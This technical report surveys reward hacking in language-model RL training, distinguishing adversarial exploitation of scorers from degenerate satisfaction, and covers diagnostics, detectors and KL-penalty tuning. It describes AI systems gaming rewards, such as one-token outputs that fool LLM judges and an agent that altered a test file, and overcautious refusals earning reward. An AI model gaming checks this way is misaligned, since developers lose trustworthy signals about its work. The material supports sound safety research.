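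Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy can earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every prompt. A policy that solved every problem correctly would earn no more than one that always answers 1. Always answering 1 is far easier to learn, and it works immediately on new problems. This would explain why the policy gave the same answer to every problem, even though each problem was voted on separately.

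The researchers saw no such collapse when they trained on only the 30 problems of a single competition. For nearly every problem, the policy's answers converged on one, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the answers to each one soon agreed and the reward provided no further training signal. With thousands of problems, new disagreements kept arising, and the policy could remove them all by giving the same answer to every problem.

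This is less clearly degenerate satisfaction than the cases with constraints. If the criterion is agreement, the program measured it perfectly and the policy met it trivially. But the researchers used agreement to estimate correctness, and if correctness is the criterion, the program was wrong about nearly every problem by the end. The collapse still happened in the way this section describes, because "1" is an ordinary answer that the model must have given to some problems before training, and the reward led it to give that answer to every problem.

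The stray words around the answer have a different cause. The program compared only the final answers, so the rest of the text did not affect the reward. Only a KL penalty with a beta of 0.001 discouraged incoherent text. The policy's divergence from the original model rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall.

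## Telling the two failures apart in a training run

Developers usually notice either failure when the reward climbs while the outputs get worse. The reward curve seldom reveals the cause. A reader could not use the curves alone to distinguish the run by Huang and colleagues, where the reward surged because a judge accepted outputs such as "{", from the run by Shafayat and colleagues, where it surged because the policy gave every problem the same answer.

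If an output that scored near the top lacks the property that the scorer should measure, the failure is adversarial exploitation. If it has the property and is still bad, the failure is degenerate satisfaction. Whether the reference model would plausibly have written the output doesn't change the diagnosis, but it affects the repair, because a KL penalty mainly discourages text that the reference model seldom writes.

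| | The reference model often writes such text | It hardly ever does |
|---|---|---|
| The output has the property | Good work, or degenerate satisfaction in ordinary text (a wedding, a copied sentence) | Degenerate satisfaction in strange text (five keywords repeated to reach a minimum length) |
| The output lacks the property | Adversarial exploitation in fluent text (a padded answer, a confident wrong solution) | Adversarial exploitation in gibberish ("easily easily easily") |

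Judging by appearances instead of asking about the property can misidentify the failure. If we take gibberish to mean a fooled scorer and readable text to mean a correct one, we classify the weddings and "easily easily easily" correctly but misclassify a padded answer or a string of repeated keywords.

### Fluent text that the scorer overrates

Most known ways of fooling a reward model or a language model judge use readable text. Zhang and colleagues sort earlier work on these weaknesses into six groups, five of which involve readable text. One of these five is length bias, where a reward model mistakenly scores a longer answer higher even though the extra words don't make it more helpful.

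*HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 pairs of answers for finding such errors, each with one good answer and one flawed one. Some flawed answers cite fake authorities or skip a necessary reasoning step, and others answer a related but different question. A developer can score the pairs with a reward model and see where the flawed answer scores higher.

The overrated text can also be very short. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model judge compared each answer with the correct one. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, with phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." and no solution after them. The judge consistently accepted them. This is adversarial exploitation, because the judge accepted outputs that contained no correct answer. A developer might well mistake it for degenerate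 satisfaction, since the outputs look like the one-word answers that really do satisfy a constraint on word use.

### Strange text that earns its score

A reward based on a word list can produce the opposite combination. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained small language models to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. They used VADER, a published list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Each word's value is the average of ten ratings. The reward for a text s, including its opening, was

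Reward(s) = clip( (1/5) · Σ V(token), −10, +10 )

Here V is a word's value in the list, and clip sets any result above 10 to 10 and any result below −10 to −10.

The list gives "great" a value of 3.1, and the reward is a fifth of the summed values, so each "great" adds 0.62. After a neutral opening, sixteen of them bring the reward to 9.92. A seventeenth would bring it to 10.54, but the reward is capped at 10. A policy can therefore get the highest possible reward by writing "great" seventeen times.

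If the criterion is how much positive language a text contains, this score is correct and the output is a case of degenerate satisfaction, however odd it looks. If the criterion is how favorable an opinion the text expresses, the formula scores the output too high, because seventeen "greats" express a barely more favorable opinion than two. The formula can also misscore fluent text, since it adds 0.62 for "great" even when the word follows "hardly".

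Marks and colleagues capped the reward because training collapsed without bounds. Their trained models stayed far below the cap, with average rewards of 1.43 to 2.07, about what two or three uses of "great" would earn. A KL penalty with a beta of 0.5 may have kept the models from repeating themselves. The models were also very small, at 70 to 160 million parameters, and may not have learned that repetition raised the reward.

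### The tests, in order

The first step is to read the highest-scoring outputs along with a random sample, so that a few unusual outputs aren't mistaken for the whole run. Fluent mistakes are harder to spot than gibberish, empty answers or endless repetition. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a paper on short strings that flip a judge's verdict, gives an example in which a policy reduces sin 600° to sin 240°, places 240° in the fourth quadrant (it is in the third) and gets the answer wrong. The judge accepted the answer, and a person looking only for strange text might too.

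The diagnosis can also depend on which checkpoint a developer reads. In another run from the same paper, the policy wrote gibberish at step 167, and the judge accepted it after hallucinating the words "THE NUMBER IS 120". From step 169 onward the policy wrote nothing, and the judge accepted that too. The judge was wrong both times, since an empty answer isn't correct either, but a developer who read only the later outputs might mistake the failure for degenerate satisfaction because an empty answer is so trivial.

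The next step is to compute each output's total log-probability under the reference model and divide it by the number of tokens to get an average. The trained policy is unsuitable for this because it gives a high probability to whatever it has learned to write. Any particular long sentence is very improbable, so these figures mean little without comparing them to the figures for the reference model's own answers to the same prompts. An average far below the usual range for those answers indicates strange text.

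The total log-probability can make a very short output look ordinary. "Thought process:" followed by nothing has only a few tokens, so its total is probably higher than that of any full solution, even though stopping there is improbable. In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the KL divergence surged as the outputs shrank, although the text was plain English. The average per token can instead hide a strange passage in a long answer. If 290 tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats each and 10 junk tokens have 12 each, the average is still only 3.3.

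Repetition can make both figures misleading, since language models give a high probability to a word that has just appeared several times. Suppose the first three "greats" have a total surprisal (negative log-probability) of 20 nats and the other fourteen add half a nat each. The total is 27 nats, while an ordinary sentence of the same length might have 51. The reference model would still write this string only about once in 500 billion tries. Each ordinary sentence is even rarer, but there are so many of them that the model writes one nearly every time. Log-probabilities far above the usual range are therefore worth checking too.

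To check whether an output has the rewarded property, researchers can rescore it with a separately trained scorer that measures the same criterion. If the new score is low, the original scorer was probably wrong. The output's log-probability can't establish whether it has the property, however strange the output is. A judge of overall quality can't tell the two failures apart, because it should give low scores to both a diverted story and gibberish.

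In programming, hidden test cases can serve as the other scorer. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by programming agents, hid some test cases from the agents. On problems with unambiguous instructions, only one of the cheating solutions it identified passed all the hidden tests, and that solution came from a Gemini model that had altered the test file.

Rescoring misleads when both scorers make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues gave the answer "Thought process:" to a range of judges on several sets of questions. These are the rates at which some of the judges accepted it:

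| Judge | Questions from many subjects | NaturalReasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 73.8% | 84.5% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude 4 | 0.5% | 2.3% |

The judge in the collapsed run was Qwen2.5-72B. If a developer had rescored that run's outputs with LLaMA3-70B, a model from a different company, it would have marked most of them correct. Claude 4 would have marked nearly all of them wrong. Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict did not reliably help. Newer judges may do better on this phrase, but a developer can't know in advance which mistakes two scorers share, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

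Paraphrasing an output and scoring it again can show whether the score depends on the content or the wording. A description of a happy wedding should still be happy when paraphrased, so a sharp fall in score suggests that the scorer was responding to particular phrases. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, has a more controlled version of this test. It scores pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as the same content at three to four times the length, or the same claims in a hedged and an authoritative tone. It then divides the average difference in score by the standard deviation of the differences. The paper calls for at least 30 pairs for each respect tested.

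A paraphrase can also remove the fault it was meant to expose. Gibberish can't be rephrased without turning it into something sensible, and the sensible version's score is no guide to the original's. Cutting off the end of the text works better for gibberish, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. When the reward is computed from a word list, a paraphrase may change the property being rewarded. If someone condenses the seventeen "greats" to "a good film", the reward falls from 10 to 0.38, because "good" has a value of 1.9 and is the only positive word left.

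Asking readers takes longer, but it settles most cases. They need to judge separately whether the output has the property and whether it is a good response to the prompt, because they will answer no to the second question for both failures. It's best to put the two questions to different people and hide the scores, since a reader who dislikes a story may mark it down for cheerfulness too. Readers can also be wrong about the property. They may accept a fluent proof without checking it, or call a nonsense string positive because it contains "love".

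Comparing outputs across prompts also helps, since a single wedding story looks unremarkable. Sampled outputs can also be scored against a different prompt. If the score barely changes, the policy can earn the reward with the same output everywhere. Neither check separates the two failures, however, because policies have repeated nonsense strings across prompts as readily as wedding stories. Repetition also isn't always a fault, since "yes" is the correct answer to many questions.

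At this stage, it is worth mixing in some of the reference model's ordinary outputs for comparison. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested language models on groups of programming attempts and found that they detected cheating better when a group contained more honest attempts. The same is probably true of people.

### An example with invented numbers

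Suppose a positive-sentiment scorer gives three 24-token continuations of a story scores of 1, 5 and 12. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary | Trivial | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in training | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Log-probability under the reference model, in nats | −72 | −60 | −216 |
| The same, per token | −3.0 | −2.5 | −9.0 |
| Score from a separately trained scorer | 1 | 4 | −2 |
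| Score after paraphrasing | 1 | 5 | no paraphrase possible |
| Readers who call it cheerful | 40% | 95% | 10% |
| Readers who call it a good continuation | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Share of other prompts with nearly the same output | 0% | 70% | 90% |

The gibberish is a case of adversarial exploitation. It is far less probable than the other two outputs, and neither the separate scorer nor the readers rate it as cheerful. The trivial output passes every test of cheerfulness and is even more probable than the ordinary one, so a developer who relied on log-probabilities would miss the problem, which shows up only in the last two rows.

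Suppose the separate scorer had learned from the same data as the original and gave the gibberish a 10. The two scorers would agree, and strange but cheerful text could have the same low log-probability. The readers' answers about cheerfulness would be the only good evidence that the scorers were wrong.

### Two readings of the wedding stories

So far this report has treated the weddings as the standard case of degenerate satisfaction, which assumes that the classifier scored them correctly. Christiano's remark that the classifier probably assigned much higher confidence to weddings than to other happy events suggests another reading. Suppose readers find a reunion and a wedding equally cheerful, but the classifier gives the reunion log odds of 5 and the wedding 8. In that case, the extra 3 points are the classifier's error and the reason the policy chose weddings. On this reading, the anecdote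 is partly a case of adversarial exploitation in ordinary text.

A developer with the classifier could test this by collecting scenes of weddings, reunions, births and graduations that readers rate as equally cheerful, and comparing their scores. Even a large gap wouldn't be fully conclusive, because log odds measure the classifier's confidence that a text is positive, not how positive the text is. Higher confidence for weddings might be justified, perhaps because reunions also appear in sad stories. In that case the mistake was using the classifier's confidence as a measure of happiness.

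Nobody has published the scores, so the question remains open. But the classifier's errors can explain only why the stories ended in weddings rather than other happy events. If every happy event earned the same reward, training would still favour steering a burglary story towards whichever one followed most naturally. The endings would vary more, but the burglary would still disappear. Degenerate satisfaction therefore seems the better description of the main fault.

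### What detection studies have found

Researchers have built many detectors for reward hacking, but mainly to determine whether an output is a hack at all. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined material from eleven public data sets and had six language models judge 5,021 outputs. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it would rate a random hacked output as more suspicious than a random honest one about 96% of the time. The strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long records of agents using tools than on the other material.

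Quan and colleagues sort hacks into six categories by the type and target of the behavior. One category, output style gaming, includes a recommendation letter that was stuffed with superlatives because its score depended partly on a count of positive words. The count was accurate, so this is degenerate satisfaction. But padding that a reward model wrongly scores as quality would fall into the same category, so a developer could not tell from the category whether to repair the scorer or the criterion.

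In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover what a policy learned to pursue. They take one response from the trained model and four from the original model to the same prompt, and train a network to pick out the trained model's response. They use the network's score as a reconstruction of the reward. They then break this score into contributions from many small features and look for features that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual on known hacked outputs.

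IR³ detected three kinds of hacking, with AUROCs of 0.91 for a synthetic case, 0.88 for length bias and 0.86 for excessive refusals. The training reward and simple rules such as measuring length scored between 0.58 and 0.79. Length bias is arguably adversarial exploitation, because padding raises a score that should measure quality. Excessive refusal is arguably degenerate satisfaction, because refusing an innocent request really does meet a criterion of harmlessness. IR³ detected both with the same procedure, without distinguishing them. Its features might give a developer a clue, since they included redundant restatement and list-like padding for length bias, and stock safety phrases for refusals. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples of the hack, so someone must already have recognized the problem.

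In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to search for a reward model's weaknesses and another to recognize the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They tested the method on flattery, length bias and cheating in code. This detector, too, estimates only how likely a response is to be an exploit.

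Some detectors measure how unusual an output is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares an output's representation inside the reward model with those of outputs from before reward training, and flags the output if a distance that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Hacked responses consistently stood out across 4 language models and 15 data sets. The paper's examples of hacks include redundant and overcautious answers, so the method can flag fluent text. But it would probably miss a policy that copies sentences more often than the original model did, because each copied summary resembles some that the original model wrote.

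Other methods measure the gap between the reward and the real goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors for game-playing and control tasks. Together, they found 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacks. The detector for specification gaming compares the training reward with the true objective, so it measures only the total gap (r − u in the earlier notation), which is large in both failures.

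*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) looks instead for answers that took suspiciously little reasoning, and tests this method on clues left in the prompt and flaws in the reward model. Low effort can't tell the two failures apart either, because both let a policy avoid the work.

Instructions for language model monitors often combine the two failures. For example, a prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) requests a single score from 0 to 10 that covers both outputs that meet the success criteria without solving the task and outputs that exploit knowledge of how the evaluation works. A developer could replace it with two questions, one about the property and one about the task, with little extra work.

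*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, comes closest to drawing the distinction. It lists the exploitation of learned rewards and the neglect of unmeasured qualities as separate mechanisms within reward hacking. It also recommends that anyone reporting a case state the rule they used to identify the exploit and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole.

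## Setting the penalty for leaving the reference model

When a policy starts to exploit its reward, developers often try raising the KL penalty first, because beta is a single number and changing it requires no new labels. The penalty works much better against gibberish than against outputs about weddings or copied sentences.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, let ρ(y) be the reference model's probability of writing output y, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the score. Training with the penalty maximizes

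J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence. To derive the formula given earlier for the best policy, define

π*(y) = ρ(y) · e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) · e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β ln Z. When we substitute this into J, the ρ terms cancel, leaving

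J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore largest when π is π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating a belief on evidence. The reference model is the starting belief about what to write, and e<sup>r/β</sup> is the evidence from the reward. Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a text is positive. With a β of 1, the best policy writes what the reference model would write, given that the text is positive. With a β of 0.1, the formula weights each text by the tenth power of that probability, as if ten independent judges all had to call the text positive.

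If beta is zero, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring output, or chooses among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should be able to write more than one thing. So a developer with a reliable scorer may still want some penalty to preserve variety.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the formula to compare two outputs, a and b:

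π*(a) / π*(b) = ρ(a) / ρ(b) · e<sup>(r(a) − r(b))/β</sup>

The penalty discourages outputs only for being improbable under the reference model. A policy that always writes an output with probability p under that model incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/p). If the reference model is equally likely to write a good story and a bad one, the penalty is the same for both, so the policy will favor the bad one if it scores higher.

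### An example with three kinds of output

Suppose every output the reference model can write for some prompt is ordinary, trivial or gibberish, and all outputs of one kind get the same score. The figures are invented.

| | Ordinary | Trivial | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | about 1 | 0.001 | 10<sup>−40</sup> |
| Score | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Divergence if the policy writes only this kind, in nats | 0 | 6.9 | 92.1 |
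| Score minus penalty, with beta at 1 | 1 | −1.9 | −80.1 |
| Score minus penalty, with beta at 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −34.1 |
| Score minus penalty, with beta at 0.05 | 1 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

Trivial outputs overtake ordinary ones once beta falls below about 0.58, because their 4 extra points of score then exceed 6.9 times beta. Gibberish scores 7 points more than trivial outputs, but its penalty is larger by beta times 85.2 nats, so it overtakes them only when beta is below about 0.082. Between those two values, trivial outputs dominate and the penalty almost completely excludes gibberish.

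The best policy mixes the three kinds of output instead of choosing one. The last column gives the share of trivial outputs after a repair to the scorer lowers the score for gibberish from 12 to 0.

| Beta | Ordinary | Trivial | Gibberish | Trivial, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 100% |
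| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With beta at 0.5, the repair makes no practical difference, because the policy would have written gibberish only about once in 10<sup>31</sup> outputs. With beta at 0.05, the repair removes the gibberish, but the policy moves to trivial outputs. A developer who found gibberish at 0.05 and raised beta to 0.1 instead of making the repair would also get trivial outputs. Someone checking only for gibberish would consider either change a success.

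Raising beta above 0.58 reduces the share of trivial outputs, but it also keeps the policy from learning much. Suppose one output in a hundred under the reference model is a good, cheerful story that scores 3. The policy produces mostly ordinary outputs when beta is high and mostly trivial ones when it is low, so the share of good stories peaks in between, at about 14% with beta near 0.58. It can't go higher because the trivial outputs score higher than the good stories and aren't rare enough under the reference model for the penalty to offset the difference.

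A policy can also change abruptly. In the example, lowering beta from 1 to 0.3 raises the share of trivial outputs from 5% to 99.8%.

### Setting a target in nats

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted beta automatically to keep the policy near it. Each update raised beta by up to 2% if the policy was further from the reference model than the target, and lowered it by up to 2% if it was closer. The target was 6 nats for policies trained on human judgments of vivid description and 10 nats for those trained on human judgments of positive sentiment.

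A target divergence in nats is easier to interpret than a value of beta. A divergence of 6 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference model does once in about 400 outputs. With 10 nats, the policy can always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 outputs, and with 20 nats, once in 485 million. A policy with a target of 10 nats can therefore put a wedding in every story if one in a thousand of the reference model's stories already has one, but it can't write gibberish in every story if the reference model does so with probability 10<sup>−40</sup>.

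Before choosing a KL target, a developer can sample a few thousand outputs from the reference model and count the trivial ones that score well. If they make up one in a thousand, any target above 7 nats would let the policy produce nothing else. The count won't reveal kinds of trivial output too rare to appear in the sample, and a policy may find some of those too.

A short run can also make a penalty seem safer than it is, because a longer run with the same penalty can find outputs that the short one missed. On the mock sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each divergence from the reference model by sampling many of that model's continuations and reweighting them with the formula. After training on two million continuations, their policies scored well below that estimate, but longer training largely closed the gap.

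The penalty also does not test whether the reward is correct. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. A flipped reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training then optimized the policy for negative sentiment, while the penalty still pushed its output towards natural language.

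Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only once training had finished. They later suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a run. The text stayed fluent throughout, so its fluency was not evidence that the objective was correct.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

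*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a strict limit on divergence keeps a policy's behavior sensible. The policy wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

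The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised it enough to prevent this, the policy learned nothing. They then built a policy that could not exceed a set total divergence over a whole conversation, and gradually raised this limit during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, but discarded one of the four because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

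With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with empty messages too. The classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. A happy reply would earn more, but empty exchanges are short, and rewards are summed over the conversation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.95, while an empty one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5. A conversation of 256 tokens has room for six friendly exchanges, which earn 5.7 in total, or 32 empty ones, which earn 16. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

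A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or to guarantee empty replies. The policy still used almost all of it to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The policy with more freedom to leave the reference model usually lost.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
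|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the reference model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The confidence intervals extend at most about 5 percentage points either way, so the direction is clear in every row. An old language model's judgment of what is better is weaker evidence than a person's, but few people would disagree with its judgment of a teacher who never speaks.

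Giving empty replies is closer to degenerate satisfaction than to adversarial exploitation of the sentiment classifier, because 0.5 is a fair score for an empty reply. The problem comes from summing the scores, which makes many neutral replies worth more than a few happy ones. A more accurate classifier would not stop the empty replies.

### Why total divergence matters

The policy incurred only a small penalty for producing empty lines, almost all of it from the first few. Those were improbable under the reference model, but each one made the next more likely, as with the repeated "greats", so the policy could soon continue the pattern with almost no further penalty.

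This is hard to see from the average divergence per token. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token, which suggests a policy that barely differs from the reference model. Doubling the conversation's length under the same budget halves the average to 0.04, but the behavior need not become more normal, because a longer conversation contains more text after the switch. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations while keeping the total budget fixed, empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

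A per-token limit also allows more total divergence from the reference model as outputs get longer. A limit of 0.08 nats per token allows a total of about 20 nats over 256 tokens and 200 over 2,500. In the three-class example, a total of 92 nats was enough for the model to produce gibberish every time.

Developers can estimate the total divergence from quantities they already compute. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training code usually applies the score at the end of an output and spreads the penalty over its tokens. The penalty at each token is beta times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. Developers can add up these differences over each output, then average the sums over many outputs to get the estimate.

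A policy can also keep the penalty small by changing only the part of an output that earns the reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) applies this to majority-vote rewards like the one Shafayat and colleagues used. These rewards depend only on the final answer, so changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone can gain a lot of reward for a small penalty. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time after its usual reasoning, always giving that answer adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, however long the reasoning is.

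### Why a reference model permits simple bad behavior

A total divergence of 10 nats should have ruled out anything that happens less than once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence even that often in any training set, so they conclude that Mixtral made such behavior more probable than it is among people. A reference model only estimates how people write, so a small divergence from it doesn't guarantee a small divergence from people.

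Suppose, as an extreme case, that a person never presses a certain button, but a model of that person gives pressing it a probability of one in a million because the evidence can't rule it out. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button.

Their theorem extends this worry to an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could predict a person's actions. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. No real computer can carry out this procedure, called Solomonoff induction, but it serves as a model of extremely careful prediction.

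The theorem shows that when something happens for the first time and is simple to describe, some policy can earn close to the highest possible reward with only a small total divergence from the imitator. The limit on that divergence is roughly the length of a program that specifies the reward, the new event, and a number combining the reward to aim for with the imitator's probability for everything that has happened so far. This limit doesn't depend on how well the person behaved.

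The proof starts with any program that has predicted the person well and adds an instruction to pursue the reward once the new event occurs. Both versions fit the past equally well because the event has never happened, so the imitator can give the original more weight only because it is shorter. If the addition takes 20 bits, the altered program keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight, and a policy that follows it diverges from the imitator by about 14 nats.

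More data helps very little. As the imitator sees more of the world, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so the shortest description of such an event gets longer. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

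The experiment supports the theorem only in part. Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator, and the researchers consider both the model and their training too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The theorem also relies on policies with nearly the highest reward being simple to describe. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test that step. It does support the claim that training can amplify a simple behavior to which the reference model assigns too high a probability.

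They propose changing the reference model instead of the penalty. The new reference model would be a more pessimistic imitator of the person. It would give each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person gives it, and would ask for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is also close to the person's. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, so they could not test it. They also concede that such a system would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and that staying close to human behavior could limit what a very capable system achieves.

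Choosing another measure of distance may make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves but not how improbable the outputs it moves to were under the reference model. With a limit of 5%, a policy could write the highest-scoring gibberish in nearly 5% of its outputs, even if the reference model imitated a person perfectly.

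### Errors too large for the penalty

Even against gibberish, the penalty works only if the scorer's errors aren't too large. In the three-class example, a score of 12 could not make up for a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup> at any reasonable beta. If the gibberish scored 1,000, beta would have to be about 11 to keep the policy from producing mostly gibberish. At that beta, the policy would learn almost nothing from differences of a few points between other outputs.

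*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If such errors make the scores heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence from the reference model close to zero, though their outputs are no better on average than that model's.

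These policies write overrated outputs only occasionally. The next table compares two invented scorers. Under the reference model, a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for the heavy-tailed scorer and e<sup>−t</sup> for the light-tailed one. In every row, the overrated outputs add at least 10 points to the average reward.

| Score of the rare outputs | How often the policy writes them | Divergence, heavy-tailed | Divergence, light-tailed |
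|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light-tailed scorer, gaining 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference model, however the policy gains them. With the heavy-tailed scorer, the policy can gain the same 10 points with an arbitrarily small divergence by writing outputs that are stranger but rarer. Raising beta doesn't solve this, because Z is infinite at every value of beta. The formula for the best policy therefore breaks down, and there is always more reward available than the penalty takes away.

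No real scorer is strictly heavy-tailed, since a language model with a limited output length can write only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues count a scorer as heavy-tailed if its scores get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range they cover. They also note that the policies in their proof are only one way to earn a high reward, and that actual training may well find another.

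Their tests on two open reward models were mostly reassuring. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and one also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings. A policy that wrote their best string 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by over 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

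This is limited evidence about the most extreme scores. For the reward model that Zhang and colleagues later attacked, the scores of random strings did not suggest that high-scoring gibberish existed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the possible strings and can't rule out a heavy tail.

Limiting the range of the score also limits its errors. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that when the reward is either 0 or 1, the best policy can't make any output more than e<sup>1/β</sup> times as probable as it was under the reference model. With a β of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, far too small to make text with a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup> common. With a β of 0.001, it is about 10<sup>434</sup>, so the limit has no effect in practice.

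Limiting the score discards useful information when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A limit also doesn't help against trivial outputs, which can reach the top of any range.

They also prove a more hopeful result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an output's true value, and that value has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as beta approaches zero. But they define error as the whole difference between the score and the true value, so it includes flaws in the criterion as well as the scorer's mistakes. In the wedding example, the error is large because the story is poor, so it depends on the true value and the result doesn't apply. The researchers say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

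### What current training recipes do

Many recent training runs on math and programming have no KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, calls removing it common practice and reports that removal allows larger changes to the policy without leading to over-optimization or unstable training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the argument that the penalty is needlessly conservative when a model reasons at length before answering. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports omitting the penalty because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

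Yoon and colleagues measured a decline in answer quality between OLMo 3 checkpoints that is hard to reconcile with the claim about over-optimization, though the cause of the decline is uncertain. A penalty might not have prevented it, because the short answers that satisfy such constraints are fairly ordinary text.

Other developers keep a penalty but vary it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a corrected way of estimating the divergence and reports that the best strength differs between subjects. For math, a weak penalty or none can work better. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts with a beta of 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes it after 80. In a run without the penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stopped improving earlier. The penalty is used here to keep the policy trying different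 outputs, not to protect the scorer.

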